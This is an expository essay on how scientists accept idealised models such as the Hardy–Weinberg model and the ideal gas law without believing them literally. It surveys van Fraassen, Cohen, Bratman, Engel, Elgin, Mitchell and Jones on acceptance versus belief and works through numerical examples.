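# Accepting a scientific or economic model without believing what it literally says

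## Why scientists rely on models they know to be false

In science and economics, a model is a simplified system, described in words, equations or code, that people study to learn about some part of the world, called the model's target. Engineers put a small wooden car in a wind tunnel to find out about the air resistance of a real one, physicists picture a gas as a collection of billiard balls, and ecologists use a pair of equations to describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall.

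Such models nearly always contain idealisations, assumptions that their users know to be false of the target. Astronomers treat planets as points with mass but no size. Economists write about buyers who know everything and never miscalculate. These assumptions misdescribe the target rather than just leaving things out. A model of Jupiter's orbit that omits the planet's colour is incomplete but not false, whereas one that gives Jupiter a diameter of zero is wrong about Jupiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* links this kind of distortion to Galileo, who simplified this way when a problem was too hard to handle in full, and philosophers still speak of "Galilean" idealisation.

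Believing a claim means taking it to be true, while accepting a claim or model means treating it as a basis for reasoning or action for some purpose, whether or not one believes it (philosophers differ over the details). An astronomer who computes Jupiter's path using a model that treats the planet as a point accepts the model without believing that Jupiter is a point.

A model's face-value content is the description of the target you get by reading every assumption literally. In the astronomer's case, it includes the claim that Jupiter has no width. The model's real content is what a competent user claims about the target by using the model. Here that is presumably more modest, such as that Jupiter's width has a negligible effect on its orbit.

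### The Hardy–Weinberg model

In 1908, G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg each published the model at the centre of population genetics, the study of how gene variants spread and disappear in populations. The model concerns a gene with two variants, or alleles, A and a. Every animal carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent, so its genotype is AA, Aa or aa.

Suppose that 60% of the copies of a gene in a population are A and 40% are a. If the animals mate at random, producing an offspring is like drawing twice from a bag in which 60% of the balls are marked A and the rest a. The chance of drawing A both times is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance of drawing a both times is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A mixed pair can form in two ways, with A from the father or A from the mother, so its chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. In general, if p is the frequency of A and q is the frequency of a, the chances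 of AA, Aa and aa are p², 2pq and q².

Populations with the same frequency of A reach the same genotype proportions after one round of random mating, whatever mix of genotypes they start with. A population with 50% AA, 20% Aa and 30% aa also has A at a frequency of 0.6 (0.5 plus half of 0.2), and its offspring are 36% AA, 48% Aa and 16% aa. The frequency of A among the offspring is 0.36 plus half of 0.48, which is again 0.6, so the proportions stay the same in every later generation unless something disturbs the population.

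The model needs five assumptions to produce this result exactly: random mating, no mutation, no migration, no selection (no genotype survives or breeds better than another) and an infinite population. The population must be infinite to eliminate drift, the geneticists' term for chance changes in the frequencies from one generation to the next. If the next generation consists of 50 trout, it holds 100 copies of the gene, and the frequency in a random draw of 100 copies will typically differ from 0.6 by about 0.05. With a million trout, the typical difference is below 0.0004, but it is zero only in an infinite population.

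No real population meets these conditions. Waples (2014) notes in *Testing for Hardy–Weinberg Proportions* that no natural population is infinitely large. Mating is not fully random either. Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, quote the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who points out in *True Enough* (2017) that even animals that are otherwise indiscriminate must be near each other to mate.

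### What biologists do with it

The model lets biologists describe a population much more briefly. A biologist who trusts the formulas can record a handful of allele frequencies and calculate the much larger set of genotype frequencies from them.

The model also provides a baseline. To measure how much migration has altered a population, a scientist has to know what the gene frequencies would have been without migration, and the model supplies those figures. Waples repeats a comparison with Newton's first law of motion, under which a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. Forces act on every actual body, but few people object to the law for that reason.

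Much of the model's everyday use comes from cases that don't fit it. Suppose a fisheries biologist nets trout from a lake, finds allele A at a frequency of 0.6, and expects 48% of the fish to be Aa. She counts 30%. One explanation is that the lake holds two stocks that do not interbreed, one with A at 0.9 and one with A at 0.3. Each stock fits the formulas on its own, with 18% and 42% Aa, and a catch drawn equally from both averages 30%. The shortfall is therefore evidence of separate stocks, which she could not have seen from the boat.

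Laboratory errors can also make data depart from Hardy–Weinberg proportions. Waples recounts a study of eels in which all 43 animals in a sample were recorded as having the mixed genotype. Under the Hardy–Weinberg formulas, the expected share of mixed genotypes is never above one half, so the odds against such a sample are roughly nine trillion to one. The sensible conclusion is that the test was not measuring what the laboratory thought it was, but the researcher reported the enormous test statistic and continued anyway. In the Castro case, a court dispute over DNA evidence, a critic objected that the testing company's own Hispanic reference sample was far from Hardy–Weinberg proportions. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 2*, the typing system had probably recorded some people with two different alleles as having two identical ones.

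The model falsely assumes an infinite population, and biologists use the resulting error to estimate the number of breeding parents in a real one. In a finite population, mixed genotypes turn up slightly more often than the predicted 2pq, by a proportion of about 1/(2N), where N is roughly the number of breeding parents. For 25 parents the excess is 2%, which raises a predicted frequency of 0.48 to about 0.49. For a thousand parents, hardly any laboratory could detect it.

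Even a close fit to the data is not evidence that the model's assumptions are true, so biologists must have some other justification for relying on it. Waples illustrates this with 10,000 imaginary eels: 6,400 AA, 3,200 Aa and 400 aa, the numbers the formulas predict when the frequency of A is 0.8. If 36% of the AA eels, 60% of the Aa eels and all of the aa eels survive, that leaves 2,304, 1,920 and 400 respectively. More than half of the eels have died and the frequency of A has fallen to about 0.71, yet the survivors fit the formulas exactly for the new frequency. The test cannot detect this strong selection, however many eels biologists count.

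### Vaihinger's "as if"

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger (1852–1933) built a system on such cases in *The Philosophy of "As If"*, published in 1911, the first part of which he had drafted by 1877. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, he separated hypotheses, which a scientist puts forward as possibly true and hopes to confirm, from fictions, which have the form "A is to be regarded as if it were B" when A is not B. For example, scientists treat the sun and the earth as points. Vaihinger held that a fiction must be justified by its usefulness to the progress of science, but insisted that this usefulness does not make it true. Fine (1998), in *Fictionalism*, considers his philosophy perhaps the fullest expression of the view that science often relies on useful fictions. Bas van Fraassen drew the best-known modern distinction between acceptance and belief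 in 1980. In his view, a scientist may accept a theory while believing only what it implies about observable things.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

Frigg and Nguyen set out the difficulty as three claims, each of them attractive when taken alone:

1. Veritism: only what is true can be acceptable as part of our knowledge.
2. Literalism: a model's claims about its target must be read at face value.
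3. Much of what science produces is false when read literally, and is acceptable all the same.

"Acceptable" here means fit to serve as a premise, a rule of inference or a basis for action when the aim is to know or understand something. This excludes falsehoods that people adopt to feel better.

The case for veritism is that inquiry is supposed to end in knowledge, and nobody can know something that is false. Literalism is also attractive, because scientists who could reinterpret a model whenever it failed would never have to admit that it had failed. The third claim describes scientific practice, and the Hardy–Weinberg model is one example.

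Suppose a biologist applies that model to the trout in a large lake. If literalism is right, she is saying that the lake contains infinitely many trout. That is false, so if veritism is also right, her model is unacceptable. Yet the model is respectable population genetics. Literalism, veritism and the claim that her model is acceptable therefore can't all be true.

Frigg and Nguyen agree with Elgin in rejecting the "eschatological" response, which gives up the third by holding that false models either sit at the edges of science or will be discarded as their subjects mature. The ideal gas law is central to thermodynamics, as Hardy–Weinberg is to population genetics. Nor do sciences seem to shed their idealisations as they advance, and current theories contain as many as their predecessors did. Even if some later science were free of falsehoods, that would not account for how current science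 already predicts and explains with false models.

Another problem with waiting for a more realistic model is that some idealisations cannot be removed without wrecking the model, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Robert Batterman and Collin Rice. In many textbook cases, a physicist can put the friction back in and make the model more accurate. A geneticist can likewise add migration to the Hardy–Weinberg model, and for some purposes should, but she can then no longer use it as a baseline for measuring migration.

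Some idealised models can fairly be called nearly true. The ice on a rink has little friction, for example, so a model with none is close. Elgin denies that this helps with the trout, because no population is nearly infinite, and a million is no closer to infinity than fifty is. The prediction of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 can be nearly right. But somebody who says that only the prediction counts, and that the infinite population was never part of the claim, is no longer reading the model literally and so gives up the second claim on the list.

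That leaves veritism and literalism. Elgin denies veritism, which changes the user's attitude to the model but not the model's content. On this view, the biologist's model does describe a lake with infinitely many trout, and she accepts this false description for her purposes without believing it. Frigg and Nguyen prefer to deny literalism, which changes the content and lets the attitude be ordinary belief. On their reading, the biologist claims only that there are enough trout for drift to be negligible, so that the genotypes should come out close to the predicted proportions. She may well believe that, because it may well be true. They prefer this option chiefly because it fits how scientists handle their models and because so much other philosophy assumes veritism, though they say they have no conclusive argument for it. One could also deny both claims, but they know of nobody in the debate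 who does.

A biologist who denies literalism and one who keeps literalism but denies veritism would do the same calculations and expect the same numbers from the lake. They differ in how they explain the model's failure in a pond with fifty trout, where drift is no longer negligible. For the first, the claim she makes with the model is true of the lake but false of the pond. For the second, the model is equally false of both, since neither holds infinitely many fish, so she has to explain the difference by whether accepting the model still serves her purpose.

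## What accepting a model is, and whether it differs from believing it

A biologist who reads the Hardy–Weinberg model literally but still uses it will say that she accepts it without believing it. This distinction holds only if acceptance is a different state of mind from belief. Some philosophers suspect that it isn't, and that a person who predicts, explains and plans with a theory exactly as a believer would does believe it, even if she doesn't call it belief. Whether they are right depends partly on what acceptance is, and the philosophers who have defined it since 1980 had rather different cases in mind.

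### Van Fraassen on things nobody can observe

Van Fraassen devised his notion of acceptance for scientific theories, especially their claims about things nobody can perceive, such as electrons. In his view, which he calls constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning right about everything observable, including events that nobody happens to watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* divides acceptance into a belief that the theory is empirically adequate and a commitment to describe new phenomena in its terms, pursue the research it suggests, and bet that nothing will force scientists to give it up. A person can therefore accept a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

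Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, uses light as his example. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box that a lamp shines into without the beam hitting anything inside. An observer looking through the viewport sees only blackness until she uses a lever to move an object into the beam. Then she sees a brightly lit object, but still not the light. She could use a theory of light to design lenses and predict shadows without having an opinion on whether light is a thing that travels. (Aristotle thought it was a state of the medium between the eye and the object.) Van Fraassen calls someone who neither believes nor disbelieves the unobservable part of an accepted theory a "scientific agnostic". He says science requires no more of scientists than this kind of acceptance, though he does not tell them to be agnostics.

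### Acceptance as a policy

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) covers jury verdicts and self-deception as well as science. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not one feels that it is true. His example is a defence attorney who is sure that her client is guilty but prepares the case on the premise that he is innocent. McKaughan and Elliott (2015) note that accepting a claim also commits a person to whatever she acknowledges follows from it. If the attorney accepts that her client is innocent and that the victim was shot, she must also accept that somebody else fired the gun.

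Bratman (1992), in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, even though it is relevant in both. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, retells his example of a woman who wants to build a house but is not sure she has the money to do it all at once. She collects estimates from contractors and uses the highest ones to decide whether to start. She does not believe the house will cost that much, and if she were betting on the final bill, with the closest guess winning, she would reason differently. Bratman denies that such acceptance is mere supposition or pretence, and the example supports him, since she may call off the project because of that figure.

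Elgin needs acceptance for a different purpose, to let scientists use falsehoods without believing them. Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, follows Cohen in treating acceptance as a policy, and defines it as being willing and able to use a claim in inference or action when one's ends are cognitive, that is, when one is trying to know or understand something. This last condition excludes Cohen's attorney, whose aim is an acquittal. Elgin also argues that a juror can believe, with justification, that the defendant did it and still vote to acquit in good conscience. This is because a judge may tell jurors to disregard evidence they have good reason to trust, and because, under the law, convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. Elgin concludes that criminal trials are a poor guide to what an inquirer should accept.

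Engel agrees with most of this but thinks that Cohen and Bratman have made acceptance too independent of belief. He distinguishes two things called acceptance. One is assent, the conscious judgement that something is true, which is how a belief ordinarily shows itself when the question comes up. The other is pragmatic acceptance, or taking something for granted for a purpose, which can occur without the corresponding belief. Only pragmatic acceptance matters for false models, and Engel argues that even this depends on belief. A man who thinks rain is likely but hates carrying an umbrella might stop dithering by taking it for granted that it will rain, but he would not have done so if he had thought rain unlikely. Taking rain for granted on a cloudless day with a dry forecast would be more like the habit attributed to Schopenhauer of always sitting near the door in case of fire, which Engel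 says may have been prudent but may be better called a mania.

The attorney is a harder case for Engel, because she believes the opposite of what she accepts. He replies that she has to adopt the premise of innocence only because she believes her client guilty. This isn't convincing, because an attorney who thought her client innocent would plead the same case from the same premise. People do seem to adopt such policies because of other beliefs that make them sensible, which is a weaker version of Engel's claim. The attorney presumably believes that trials go better when every defendant has someone arguing for him. Similarly, a geneticist who treats a lake's trout as infinitely many relies on the belief that there are enough of them for chance to make little difference.

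### Where the accounts disagree

Cohen and Engel both treat acceptance as voluntary and belief as involuntary. Engel remarks that he could not believe his trousers were on fire however much somebody paid him. Adopting a policy of acceptance is much easier, and Dellsén, in *Reconstructed Empiricism*, compares it to deciding to become a vegetarian or to exercise three times a week. Bratman's practical pressures also make most sense if the agent has some say in what she accepts. Elgin adds that willingness is not enough, so a student who cannot do the algebra of the Hardy–Weinberg model cannot yet accept it. Van Fraassen thinks that belief is partly a matter of choice too, so he cannot distinguish it from acceptance by saying that only acceptance is up to us. He discusses the physicist Siméon Poisson, who was convinced that light consists of particles and designed an experiment to refute the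 rival wave theory, which it ended up supporting. Van Fraassen says that Poisson was not irrational to believe as he did, and would not have been irrational to suspend judgement either.

Van Fraassen also differs from the other four on whether acceptance can vary with context. The others let a person accept something for one purpose and drop it for another. Engel points out that it would be absurd to believe on Wednesdays that Hong Kong is a noisy town and disbelieve it on Sundays, but the attorney can drop her premise when she goes home for dinner. Elgin gives an example from nuclear physics, where one model represents the nucleus as a drop of liquid and another as a rigid shell. A physicist who believed both would contradict herself, but she can accept both if she uses each only for the inferences it is good for and doesn't combine them into a single description. Van Fraassen's scientist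 has less freedom, because she expects her theory to account for all the relevant phenomena and requires new theories to be compatible with it.

For van Fraassen, acceptance comes in degrees, and someone who accepts a theory strongly will treat it as fully authoritative when answering questions. Cohen and Engel think that a person either uses a premise or does not. According to Engel, Cohen adds that claims can be more or less worthy of acceptance, and Engel thinks that this lets probability back in. He cites the philosopher D. S. Clarke, who says that the woman in the house example does not really accept that the house will cost £20,000. She accepts something closer to "£20,000 is probably more than it will cost", which depends on her own estimate of the odds. For Dellsén, acceptance can be partial in a different sense, because a person may use a theory for some scientific purposes and not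 for others. Someone may rely on Newton's mechanics for basic calculations but not for a star's parallax, the tiny shift in its apparent position as the earth moves. This sense suits models better, since a biologist may well accept for some purposes but not others that a lake holds infinitely many trout, whereas nobody accepts that to degree 0.7.

All five distinguish reasons for believing from reasons for accepting, but they disagree about how much acceptance must depend on evidence. Van Fraassen gives the example of someone who believes in angels only because the idea is comforting, which is a mistake because comfort does not make angels more likely to exist. He thinks a theory's simplicity and explanatory power do not make it more likely to be true either, but they are good reasons to accept it as long as it keeps getting observable things right. Cohen and Bratman allow purely practical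 reasons. The woman with the building plot uses the highest estimates because running out of money halfway through would be worse than waiting. Elgin is stricter. She requires a set of accepted claims to be at least as reasonable as any available alternative, and she allows falsehoods among them to depart from the truth only where the departure does not matter. For Engel, acceptance need not follow the evidence, but the beliefs underneath it should. No evidence could show that the lake holds infinitely many trout, for example, but a biologist can collect plenty of evidence about whether it holds enough.

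### Why van Fraassen's account does not fit idealised models

Van Fraassen's account of agnosticism describes someone who has no opinion about whether electrons exist. It was not designed for a biologist who uses the Hardy–Weinberg model, because she believes its assumption of an infinite population is false.

Van Fraassen does require the biologist to believe that the model is empirically adequate, meaning that what it says about observable things is true, and this also causes a problem. Unlike electrons, trout are observable, and so is the fact that a lake contains a finite number of them. Several of the model's other assumptions also concern observable events, since animals choose mates, wander in from elsewhere, and die young. Anybody counting the dead among Waples's imaginary eels could have seen that something was killing them. Read literally, the model is wrong about these things,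 so it isn't empirically adequate. Van Fraassen can't avoid this by reading it more loosely, because he insists on a literal reading and doesn't allow anyone to interpret away a theory's claim that something exists. By his definition, the biologist could accept the model only by believing something that she knows to be false.

This matters because idealised models are common. Dellsén concedes that full acceptance, where scientists rely on a theory for every scientific purpose to which it applies, may be fairly uncommon because most theories involve approximations and idealisations. Elgin reports a stronger claim by the philosopher Paul Teller, that science is made up of idealisations. For example, the speed of sound in dry air depends on the temperature, the pressure and the mixture of gases. All of these vary slightly across a room, so no sample of air has a single exact speed of sound,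 and a physicist has to pretend that the air is uniform to state one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument made by Richard Healey in 2019, that scientists can accept a theory without believing it empirically adequate, because they know that many of the best theories fail to handle a great deal.

The account can be repaired with two changes. The user need only believe that the model is close enough on the questions she is asking, not that it is right about everything observable. Her commitment must also have limits, so that she can set the model aside without having abandoned it. Both changes preserve van Fraassen's requirement that people cannot coherently commit themselves to using a theory as a practical guide if they actively disbelieve that it is reliable in practice. The biologist may disbelieve that the population is infinite, but she can't keep relying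 on the predicted 48% of mixed genotypes if she thinks it will be wildly wrong. The repaired version is close to Elgin's account, with the supporting belief that Engel asks for. It is less useful to van Fraassen, who wanted to show that scientists can do without believing in electrons.

### The objection that acceptance is just belief

Maher (1990), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, divides van Fraassen's critics into two groups. Most said it was unreasonable to accept a theory without believing it, but Simon Blackburn, Paul Horwich and Sam Mitchell made the more radical complaint that it was impossible. If accepting a theory is the same as believing it, anyone who claims to accept it without believing it is contradicting herself.

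Horwich argues in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment* that there is no genuine difference between believing a theory and being disposed to use it. He directs this argument at a whole family of views, including the philosophy of "as if". According to Dellsén, Horwich relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its typical causes and effects. For example, experimental results cause a chemist to believe in atoms, and that belief leads her to make certain predictions, give certain explanations and build certain apparatus. Van Fraassen describes acceptance as having much the same causes and effects. If the two states have the same causes and effects, functionalists have no grounds for distinguishing them. Teller draws the opposite conclusion from the resemblance, that what van Fraassen calls belief is really acceptance.

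Mitchell (1988), in *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism*, illustrates the point with a visit to the doctor. Jones has a sore throat and a temperature, which could mean diphtheria or strep throat. Diphtheria is dangerous and highly infectious, whereas an ordinary strep throat needs little more than rest and fluids. His doctors, Anne Varfass and Sal Rite, are identical twins who share a practice. Whichever twin sees him will take a swab, grow a culture on agar jelly, and examine it under a microscope twenty-four hours later. She will then either give him an injection and admit him to hospital or tell him to take a few days off work.

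Rite believes that the bacteria exist. Varfass sees the same oval blobs with dark shadows and agrees that they show which treatment will work, but has no view on whether they are bacteria. The twins make the same diagnoses, prescribe the same drugs, respond to new research in the same way, and would carry out the same experiments. Jones may never discover that they disagree unless somebody brings up philosophy.

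Mitchell concludes that Varfass is mistaken about herself. His condition on belief is that nobody who behaves the same way towards two kinds of thing, leaving aside what they say, can believe in one and be agnostic about the other. He admits that everyday talk does not always meet this condition, especially when it is about religion, but he thinks it should. Varfass's mirror image would be a doctor who says that she believes in bacteria but is agnostic about swabs and patients, and who otherwise acts like everybody else. If words alone settled what she believed, nobody could tell whether she meant the same thing by "I am agnostic" as other people do. Words like "believe" get their meaning from their connection with conduct, so Mitchell thinks we should go by conduct when it conflicts with what someone says.

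Mitchell also considers ways the twins might differ. Varfass might give up on bacteria more quickly if the evidence turned against them. Mitchell replies that believers can be just as ready to change their minds, and that hypotheses about observable things do not seem to last any longer than hypotheses about unobservable ones. Varfass might also be more likely to apply to the philosophy department at Princeton, where van Fraassen worked. Mitchell replies that this would result from what she believes about her own attitude, and he thinks that belief is mistaken.

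### Four replies

The philosopher André Kukla argues that Horwich, in trying to show that accepting a theory cannot be distinguished from believing it, uses enough concepts to draw the distinction. If so, critics can at most accuse people who claim to accept theories without believing them of misusing the word "believe". That would be a small fault, and they could adopt Horwich's use of the word and make the same point in other terms.

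The question may be about more than wording, however. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) points out that it also matters outside philosophy ("doxastic" means "about belief"). Most people rely on scientists to tell them what the world is like, and they believe the theories that scientists commit themselves to. If scientists do not believe those theories, the public may be using science in the wrong way.

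The paper's view is that scientists who commit to a theory generally believe it. A 2020 survey of practising scientists by James Beebe and Dellsén suggests otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the scientists' attitudes were largely in line with van Fraassen's account.

Maher replies to the objection by interpreting van Fraassen's "belief" as subjective probability, the degree of confidence a person shows in the bets she is willing to make. He agrees with van Fraassen that accepting a theory does not involve thinking it very probable. A physicist could spend her career working with a theory while thinking it quite likely that a later one will replace it, and still refuse an even bet on its being true. This separates acceptance from belief, but it is hard to apply to Varfass, because no observation could settle a bet between two theories that agree about everything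 observable.

Van Fraassen's own reply is that a theory could be right about everything observable and still be false. Someone who realises this can believe that the theory is right about everything observable without believing that it is true. He adds that if the objection shows Varfass's agnosticism to be empty, it shows the same of Rite's belief. But Mitchell could grant that the two claims differ and still ask what makes it the case that Varfass believes only the weaker one.

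The example of the angels gives van Fraassen a better answer to Horwich, because it concerns what causes acceptance and belief. A theory's simplicity is a good reason to accept it but a bad reason to believe it. If scientists respond to reasons in this way, acceptance and belief have different causes, and so different roles. But people often believe things for bad reasons, as Teller pointed out and van Fraassen agreed. The difference then lies in what ought to lead people to accept or believe a theory, whereas functionalists define a state by what actually does.

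Dellsén uses Cohen's definition to describe two biologists who differ in more than how they describe themselves. Alyssa, who is deeply religious, uses Darwin's theory of natural selection in all her explanations and predictions at work, but she cannot bring herself to believe any of it, including what it implies about observable things. Bertie uses the theory in the same way and believes it is right about what can be observed. Outside work, Bertie will tell people that the theory makes correct predictions, and Alyssa won't. Their attitudes also have different causes, because Alyssa could decide to use the theory but could not simply decide to find it convincing.

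What Bertie says over dinner would not persuade Mitchell, who does not count talk as behaviour. But suppose a doctor tells both Bertie and Alyssa not to take antibiotics for a cold, because needless use breeds resistant bacteria. Bertie has a reason to comply that Alyssa lacks, and this could affect whether each of them takes the drugs. The case of Varfass and Rite cannot be extended in this way, because Mitchell has set it up so that they never act differently.

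Dellsén's reply also creates a problem for van Fraassen, because if Alyssa accepts the theory, acceptance does not require even the belief that a theory is empirically adequate. Dellsén therefore turns the requirement into a rule that scientists should accept a theory only if the evidence supports its empirical adequacy. Realists, who think that acceptance is tied to truth, can adopt a stricter rule that requires evidence that the theory is true. Accepting an idealised model breaks both rules if its users read it literally. People who work with such models need a weaker rule, which requires only evidence that the model is good enough for the job.

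### Whether known falsehoods give a better reply

Mitchell mentions, as a small qualification, that scientists sometimes use a theory they do not believe. His example is Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate to within the tolerances of many instruments. He says we can take the scientists' word that they would stop using it if the instruments were more precise. But people use idealised models this way all the time, and his point suggests a way to tell acceptance from belief by conduct alone.

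Suppose that two biologists study the trout in a large lake. One accepts the Hardy–Weinberg model, while the other believes every word of it, including the claim that the population is infinite. While the lake holds a million trout, they predict the same genotype proportions and, like Mitchell's twins, are hard to tell apart. Then a drought leaves a pond with fifty fish, and in the next generation the frequency of allele A goes from 0.60 to 0.66. The first biologist isn't surprised, because chance alone can easily move the frequency that far among so few fish. The second can't put it down to chance, because she thinks the population is infinite, so she has to look for selection, migration or a laboratory error. If the local anglers ask how many trout they may take, she has no reason to set a limit. She should also be happy to bet that the pond holds more than a thousand fish, which, unlike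 a bet about electrons, can be settled by netting and counting them.

The two biologists behave differently both at work and at home, so by Mitchell's test they have different attitudes. They also differ by Horwich's test, because the believer's state leads to searches and decisions that the other's does not. This reply therefore satisfies the objectors' own tests, which van Fraassen's argument about the two claims did not.

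Someone can stop using a theory and still believe it, so her reason for stopping matters. An engineer who believes Einstein's theory of relativity will still leave it out when she designs a bridge, because the corrections are laborious and far too small to matter. Relativity would give her the right answer, only with more work. The biologist at the pond drops the infinite population because it gives her the wrong answer there, even though it would still be the easiest assumption to make. A person who believed the assumption would have no reason of that kind to drop it.

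It also doesn't matter if a biologist works only on large lakes and never reaches the point where she would stop. Mitchell takes into account what people would do, even if the occasion never arises. He counts the physicist James Clerk Maxwell as believing in the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, on the grounds that Maxwell would have tried to detect its drift if he had had a good opportunity.

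The reply gives van Fraassen much less support, because Varfass has no equivalent of the pond. If the theory of bacteria is right about everything observable, there is no case in which Rite would go on using it and Varfass would stop. The trout example shows that people can accept what they do not believe, which is enough to defend someone who uses a model she knows to be false. It does not settle whether an agnostic who uses a theory for everything is really agnostic about it.

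Horwich could still answer that the first biologist never used the claim that the population is infinite as a premise. On this answer, she was disposed to use a more careful claim, that chance hardly matters in a lake this size, and she believes that claim. Clarke argued the same way about the cost of the house. If this answer always works, accepting a model is believing something more modest than what the model literally says.

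Elgin's response to a similar proposal suggests why it does not always work. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and is strictly false of real gases. Tamer Nawar suggested that people who want to believe only truths could replace it with "PV = nRT is a partial description" or "as an idealisation, PV = nRT". Elgin grants that these may be worth believing, but says they cannot replace the equation as premises, because the physicist needs the equation itself to derive anything. Likewise, if the biologist assumes there is no drift among the trout, she can derive that the share of mixed genotypes is exactly 48%. From "drift hardly matters", she can derive only that the share is near 48%, and she needs further calculations to say how near. So she reasons from the false premise and uses the careful claim to judge when that is safe. She has to get the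 careful claim from outside the model, because the model does not specify how many trout are enough.

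## How to work out what a model really claims

A biologist who reasons from the false premise that a population is infinite also needs a more careful claim, so that she knows when her reasoning is safe. Philosophers have proposed several ways to find one. She can limit the cases that the model covers, allow for a stated error, or turn the model into a conditional about what would happen if its assumptions held. She can also keep only the part that is true about a chosen subject, or translate the model's features into features of the target, as people do when they read a map. Each of these five procedures turns the model's face-value content into a different candidate for its real content, as an example with numbers shows.

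### The ideal gas law in two containers

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature and n its amount. Chemists measure the amount in moles (a mole of carbon dioxide is about 44 grams) and the temperature in kelvins. If the volume is in litres and the pressure in atmospheres, the constant R is 0.082057. Physicists derive the law by treating the molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract each other.

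Both assumptions are false, and in 1873 Johannes van der Waals published an equation that corrects for them. For one mole it is P = RT/(V − b) − a/V², where b is the room that the molecules deny one another and a measures how strongly they attract. Standard values for carbon dioxide are b = 0.04267 and a = 3.592. At 300 K, a warm room, RT is 24.617, which gives these pressures in atmospheres:

| | 24.6 litres | 0.5 litres |
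|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law, RT/V | 24.617 / 24.6 = 1.0007 | 24.617 / 0.5 = 49.2 |
| Corrected for size only, RT/(V − b) | 24.617 / 24.5573 = 1.0024 | 24.617 / 0.45733 = 53.8 |
| Reduction for attraction, a/V² | 3.592 / 605.16 = 0.0059 | 3.592 / 0.25 = 14.4 |
| Van der Waals equation | 0.9965 | 39.5 |

The ideal gas law's predictions are about 0.4% too high for the large container and 25% too high for the small one. The van der Waals equation is also an idealised model, but it matches real carbon dioxide much more closely at high densities, so we can use its figures in place of measurements.

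### Limiting the scope

Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, starts from the fact that people often mean something other than what they literally say. A waitress who complains that a ham sandwich left without paying is talking about the customer who ordered it. Jones calls the literal, unqualified content of a scientific hypothesis its "apparent content". Its "actual content" includes all the qualifications and exceptions that scientists leave implicit.

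A chemist can limit the scope of the ideal gas law by adding the conditions under which she is willing to assert it, as in "at low densities, PV = nRT". The qualified law applies to the 24.6-litre container but does not apply to the half-litre one.

Jones argues that if scientists limit scope in a principled way, idealisations are never to blame when the actual content of a hypothesis turns out to be wrong. He has three premises:

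1. The actual content of a hypothesis misrepresents something only if it represents that thing at all.
2. If the actual content misrepresents something because of an idealisation, then the apparent content misrepresents it for that reason too.
3. The actual content does not represent anything that the apparent content misrepresents because of an idealisation.

Suppose that the actual content of the ideal gas law were wrong about the half-litre container because the law treats molecules as points. By premise 2, the apparent content would be wrong about the container for the same reason. By premise 3, the actual content would then not represent the container, so by premise 1 it could not be wrong about the container, which contradicts the supposition.

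Premise 1 is a stipulation. For example, "Barack Obama is an American citizen" does not misrepresent the temperature of the sun, because it isn't about the sun. Premise 2 is hard to dispute, since adding qualifications to a claim should not give it new ways to be false. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which Jones supports with Coulomb's law of the force between electric charges. According to a widely used physics textbook, nobody has ever found an exception to this law. Yet two metal balls with similar charges, which should repel each other, attract when they are close enough together. The law treats charged bodies as tiny compared with the distance between them, but these balls are too large for that. Jones infers that the law, as physicists mean it, does not cover them. He adds that consistent scientists must make the same exclusion wherever an idealisation causes the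 error.

Another explanation, on Elgin's view, is that the physicists accept Coulomb's law without believing it, so a pair of balls that doesn't fit the law gives them no reason to drop it. When scientists don't count something as a refutation, they could be making a modest claim, or accepting a bold one without believing it. Jones reports that the working scientists he has spoken to think the ideal gas law has a limited range. This favours his reading that the claim is modest, but the evidence is informal.

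Premise 3 also excludes the exact pressure in the 24.6-litre container from the law's actual content, because the idealisations still make the law wrong there by 0.4%. The same holds for the exact pressure of any real gas. Jones accepts the parallel result for a pendulum slowed by the air, that an equation ignoring air resistance does not represent the pendulum's exact motion. The equation must then represent something less exact, and a limit on scope does not specify how much less exact.

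Chemists also use the law outside its range. They describe a dense gas by dividing its actual pressure by the pressure the law predicts, which gives 39.5/49.2, or about 0.80, for the half-litre container. Like geneticists who measure migration by the departure from Hardy–Weinberg proportions, they are interested in how far the gas departs from the law. A chemist who doesn't read the law as a claim about dense gases can still do the division, but she needs another explanation of what she learns from it.

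### Allowing for error

A claim that allows for error includes a prediction and a tolerance, such as "RT/V is within 1% of the actual pressure". According to the van der Waals equation, this is true for a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K in any container larger than about 10.4 litres. With a tolerance of 5%, the claim is true down to about 2.2 litres. For the half-litre container, the user would need a tolerance of 25% and would probably do better with a different equation.

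This procedure provides what a limit on scope leaves out, since it states how far the real pressure may be from the calculated one. But the user can't get the tolerance from the ideal gas law. She needs measurements or a better model, and if she has a better model to hand, she may wonder why she is still using the worse one. (Usually it is because the worse one is easier to work with.)

A tolerance also applies to one quantity and may not hold for conclusions drawn from it. Suppose the air outside the 24.6-litre container is at exactly 1 atmosphere and somebody opens a valve. The ideal gas law gives a pressure inside of 1.0007 atmospheres, so carbon dioxide should flow out. The van der Waals equation gives 0.9965, so air should flow in. Someone using the ideal gas law would therefore predict the wrong direction of flow, even though her figure for the pressure is right to within half a percent.

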